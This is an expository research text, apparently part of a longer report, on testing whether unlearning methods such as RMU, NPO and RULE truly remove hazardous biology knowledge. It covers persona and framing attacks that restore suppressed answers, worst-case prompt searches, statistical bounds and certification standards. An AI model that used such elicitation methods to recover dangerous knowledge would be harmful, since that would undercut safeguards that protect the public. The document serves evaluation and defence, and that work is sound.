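The neutral text matters because Jang and colleagues restored much of the ELM model's score with only randomly generated filler in English, Hindi or Latin. If a virologist persona had the same effect, an evaluator who compared it only with the plain question would attribute the gain to the role, though any text might have produced it. No persona should contain facts that help answer the questions.

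The test should include harmless questions, some of them close to the hazardous subject. A persona that raises the unlearned model's score on everything has probably repaired general damage. WMDP's chemistry questions can serve as a neighbouring subject if chemistry was not unlearned. Feng and colleagues found that RMU left the chemistry score close to the original, while NPO lowered it. The test also needs enough harmless questions. Jang and colleagues checked general ability on 100 MMLU questions, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

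Evaluators also need to score both letter probabilities and written answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* includes a WMDP question whose answer is B, for which models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose D. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an irrelevant sentence. Only the written replies show that neither model was functioning normally. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, NPO reduced success when the models picked an option letter but increased it when they had to generate the answer.

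The main result would be the interaction for each persona. Writing $A$ for accuracy when answering, $U$ for the unlearned model, $O$ for the original, $p$ for the persona and $n$ for the neutral text, it is

$$I = \big[A(U,p) - A(U,n)\big] - \big[A(O,p) - A(O,n)\big]$$

The evaluator would calculate $I$ separately for hazardous and harmless questions and report the answer rate with each value. If a persona changes which questions a model answers, the four accuracies are calculated on different sets of questions. The evaluator can then compare only the questions answered in all four conditions, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters.

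This formula doesn't include the never-trained model, but that model's score is the baseline for interpreting the unlearned model's remaining score. If both models score 40% with the virologist persona, the unlearned model's 40% is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

The 95% margin of error on $I$ is about five points if the test uses all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the unlearned model scores near 27% and the original near 65%, and the four scores vary independently. The margin should be smaller in practice because the same questions appear in every condition. The experiment could easily detect an interaction of 17 points, but an interaction of two or three points might be noise.

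A null result could also mean that the unlearned model did not adopt the persona. To check, the evaluator can ask it harmless open questions and have someone who does not know which prompt was used rate how strongly each reply expresses the role. An unchanged hazard score is much better evidence if the persona visibly changed the model's voice.

### Separating a persona from its wording

A persona reaches the model only as text, so its effect can depend on how it is described. Suppose an unlearned model scores 27%, 29%, 28%, 46% and 30% with five descriptions of the same virologist. The average is 32%, but four of the descriptions barely changed the score. What made the fourth different matters most, and an evaluator who had written only one description would probably have missed its effect.

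Schwager and colleagues separated these effects by combining five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the question's wording and the symbols for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. That gives 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts for every questionnaire item. Every version of each component appears equally often with every version of the others, so the researchers could calculate how much of the variation in answers each component explains by itself.

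On a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, answers to two prompts that should have been equivalent differed by 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction or the option symbols usually moved answers more than rewording the persona or the question. Even in the largest models, with 14 billion weights, these four components, which should not matter, together explained more variation than the choice of persona for some items.

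That comparison sets four components against one. If all five mattered equally, the four would together account for 80% of the explained variation. If they accounted for just over 50%, the persona would still matter more than the average other component. The finding is a good reason to vary the instruction and the symbols, but not to dismiss personas as noise.

Running the full design on the WMDP biology questions would take almost four million prompts per model. An evaluator could instead draw 50 combinations at random for each question, which would take about 64,000 prompts. The design would also need some changes. Schwager and colleagues estimated only each component's separate effect, and they attribute much of the unexplained variation to combinations of components. A test of unlearning is about one such combination, persona with model, so the model has to become a component. Schwager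 and colleagues also did not reverse the order of the options or move the persona between the system prompt and the user's message. On a knowledge test, reordering the options would expose a model that always picks the same letter.

Most of their models put 10–15% of their probability on tokens that were not answer options, and two put over 30% there. Reporting this figure would take almost no extra work and would improve the usual WMDP scoring, which compares letter probabilities, because readers could see when a model was about to refuse or write nonsense. Schwager and colleagues also found that one of their smallest models barely reacted to some changes in the prompt, and they interpret this as a failure to process the prompt, not as robustness.

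### Why extra attempts reward guessing

An evaluator who has tried many framings may be tempted to count a question as known if the model got it right under any of them. The reasoning is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. But a model that guesses independently each time gets a four-option question right at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.75^k$$

The formula gives 76% for five prompts and 94% for ten, even for a model that only guesses. But real models do not guess independently. A model that always picks C will stay near 25% however many prompts the evaluator tries, and most models fall somewhere between the two. The evaluator therefore can't simply subtract the formula's result from a real score.

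*Leak@k* shows how large the inflation can be with written answers. It estimates how often at least one of $k$ sampled replies implies the correct answer. These are its results for questions about invented authors, with a small Llama model and the most varied sampling:

| Model | One reply | Best of 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never saw the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
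| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Repeated sampling revealed some remaining knowledge in the NPO model, but much less than the rise from 20.6% with one reply to 74.5% with 128 suggests. The model that never saw the facts also reached 62.2% with 128 replies, so the 74.5% doesn't mean that unlearning failed for three quarters of the facts. On a scale where that model's score is 0% and the original model's is 100%, the NPO model kept 31% of the knowledge when measured with one reply and 47% with 128.

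*Leak@k* introduces a method called RULE, which repeatedly trains the model against its most revealing replies, and presents RULE's near-zero score as a success. But a model without the knowledge would give a reply that counts as correct far more often. RULE has therefore probably taught the model to avoid such replies, which could mean the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

*Leak@k* also reports that RMU's score on WMDP biology rises sharply with more samples. A model guessing at random on this four-option test would also score higher with more samples, and the study did not include a model never trained on the WMDP material for comparison. The NPO model stayed at 26% regardless of the number of samples, as would a model that always chose the same letter.

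Choosing the framing with the best total score is a milder version of the same mistake. If a model guesses on 1,273 questions under each of 60 framings, the highest of the 60 scores will typically be about 28%. With only 100 questions, it will be about 35%, high enough to look like recovered knowledge.

The evaluator can correct for this by choosing the highest-scoring framing on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. Unlike luck, a real effect carries over to the second half. A model that guesses on 637 fresh questions would score within about 3.4 percentage points of 25% in 95% of cases. The evaluator can then swap the halves and repeat the test, so that every question is used for scoring. Questions that rely on the same fact should stay in the same half.

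Choosing a framing on one set of questions and scoring it on another keeps a lucky choice from inflating the result, but a model can still gain from shortcuts and related knowledge. To account for that gain, testers need to run the same search on a model that was never trained on the dangerous material, with as many framings and attempts as the unlearned model gets.

### What sixty failures can show

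Now suppose that none of the framings restores the knowledge. Let $p$ be the share of all framings in some pool that would restore it. If the evaluator draws $n$ framings at random, the probability that every one fails is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 60 failures, the upper bound is about 5%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 300 failures, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The evaluator must decide beforehand what counts as restoring the knowledge, for example a score ten points above the never-trained model's.

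A bound of 5% may reassure a developer who worries about ordinary users stumbling on a dangerous answer, but it is weak protection against someone persistent. If 5% of framings worked, a person who tried 100 at random would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that did. At 1% the chance would be 63%, and at 0.1% about 10%.

The draws must also be independent. Twelve personas in five wordings each make 60 prompts, but if success depends on the persona and hardly on its wording, they amount to only about 12 independent draws, and the bound is about 22%, not 5%. However many draws are made, the bound applies only to framings in the pool. A pool of English job titles does not cover a conversation in Hindi or a long piece of fiction, and an evaluator who writes the pool personally is likely to leave out framings they did not think of.

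### Four standards of proof

Testing with a single fixed framing is not enough for a certificate, because a developer can fit a method to the test prompt, even by accident. The classifier that relied on the benchmark's one-line heading performed very well until Thaker and colleagues removed the heading. A single framing still has advantages. It takes few resources, lets laboratories compare their results, and prevents anyone from picking a flattering prompt. Expert roles also rarely add more than a few points in ordinary models, which weakens the case for testing many framings there.

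Testing a model with a random sample of realistic framings can support a claim about ordinary use, with a stated margin of error. Developers could draw the framings from real conversations, so that common kinds of users count for more. The main objection is that attackers don't choose framings at random. A framing that appears once in a million conversations hardly affects the test result, but anyone can use it once somebody posts it online.

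Searching for the worst framing matches what an attacker does, and a single confirmed success refutes the certificate. Experiments by Li, Shi and colleagues show why such a search is worthwhile. The researchers define a persona as inaccessible only if it stays weak under every prompt that requests it, but their main test averages over 250 combinations of question and instruction. On 50 questions with standard prompts, their sycophancy score was 99.5 out of 100, where 100 means no sycophancy remains. A second language model then wrote five successive prompts for each question, and counting only the most sycophantic response to each question lowered the score to 75.5. Taking the worst of five replies would lower the score somewhat even without better prompts, so the prompts may explain only part of the drop.

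An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the result depends on the searchers' skill and budget. A very aggressive search can also produce a false positive, by finding a prompt that itself supplies the answers to the model.

Weight-level tests don't require anyone to guess the right prompt, and they revealed knowledge in RMU models that rewording the questions had not. They may be too strict for a hosted model that users can't retrain. Passing them is also not conclusive, because a model can pass when its knowledge is only concealed or when it is badly damaged.

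Which standard is appropriate depends mainly on what users can change:

| What users control | Tests that match | What the developer could certify |
|---|---|---|
| Their own messages, inside a fixed template | Sampled user personas and a search for the worst one, repeated whenever the template changes | Suppression in that product |
| The whole prompt | The same tests with assigned personas added | Suppression under a search of stated size |
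| The whole prompt and further training through the company | Prompt tests before and after training on data the company would accept | Suppression that survives such training |
| The weights | Weight-level tests, with personas as an additional check | Removal, as far as current tests can establish it |

A fixed framing does not appear in the table because even the most restricted users write their own messages. It is still useful for comparing methods during development.

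Outside evaluators who see only a hosted model's replies cannot retrain it, and may not see the probabilities it assigns to answer letters. They can refute a claim of removal by finding a persona that elicits the capability, but they cannot confirm the claim. If a company wants outsiders to certify removal, it has to give them the weights or let them supervise while it runs the weight-level tests.

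The certificate should also state a margin, which is the largest difference allowed between the unlearned model's score and that of a never-trained model. Suppose that on 637 held-out questions the unlearned model scores 31% under the strongest framing and the never-trained model scores 30%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as five points. A developer could therefore claim success if they had promised to stay within ten points, but not within two. A test with only 50 questions would rarely show a significant difference, so if the certificate required only "no significant difference", developers could pass more easily by asking fewer questions.

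If a model's users control the whole prompt, its developer might then certify that none of 300 framings, drawn independently from a published pool, brought its accuracy on held-out hazardous questions more than ten points above a never-trained model's. The developer would also report the result of a separate search for the worst framing, with the time and computing power it took. The developer would be certifying that the knowledge is suppressed under known conditions, not that it is gone.

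### What developers and researchers report

Current practice falls well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage severe risks. One of the 65 criteria was whether a company gives good reason to think its elicitation is thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for explaining how later improvements such as fine-tuning and added tools affect their capability assessments.

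Companies scored lower on outside checks. None scored above 25% for letting third parties review its evaluation methods, and the highest score for letting them repeat the evaluations was Anthropic's 50%. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreaks that may succeed. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has committed to. The criteria concern dangerous capabilities in general, but a persona test would fall under the one on elicitation, since an attacker can pose as an expert without any effort.

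Academic papers often omit settings that readers need. *Frontier Lag* audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. The paper proposes a 13-item checklist that covers the model's version and how the researchers elicited its answers. For unlearning, a useful entry would be the number of framings tried, including those that made no difference. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the best score is due to selection.

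Test reports need to list missing answers separately. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and reported both how harmful the answers were and how often the models answered. They also separated explicit refusals from silent drops, in which the company's service returns nothing. For one model, silent drops reached 78.6%. If a scoring program marked those blanks as wrong, the model might appear to have lost its knowledge of the subject.

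Excluding unusable answers can mislead just as badly. When Li, Shi and colleagues used gradient ascent and RMU to make models forget an impolite persona, the models scored 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100 for forgetting it. Those averages included only 19 and 3 of 250 replies, because the rest were too garbled to judge. The researchers caught this because they also rated the quality of all the replies, and both models scored about 1 out of 100.

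Full disclosure is risky on hazardous subjects, because a published list of framings that restore the knowledge would help attackers. *FUSE* releases its software and scores but restricts access to the dangerous prompts and replies. A developer could likewise publish the number of personas tried, how they were chosen and the scores, but give the exact wording of the successful ones only to evaluators who need to repeat the test.
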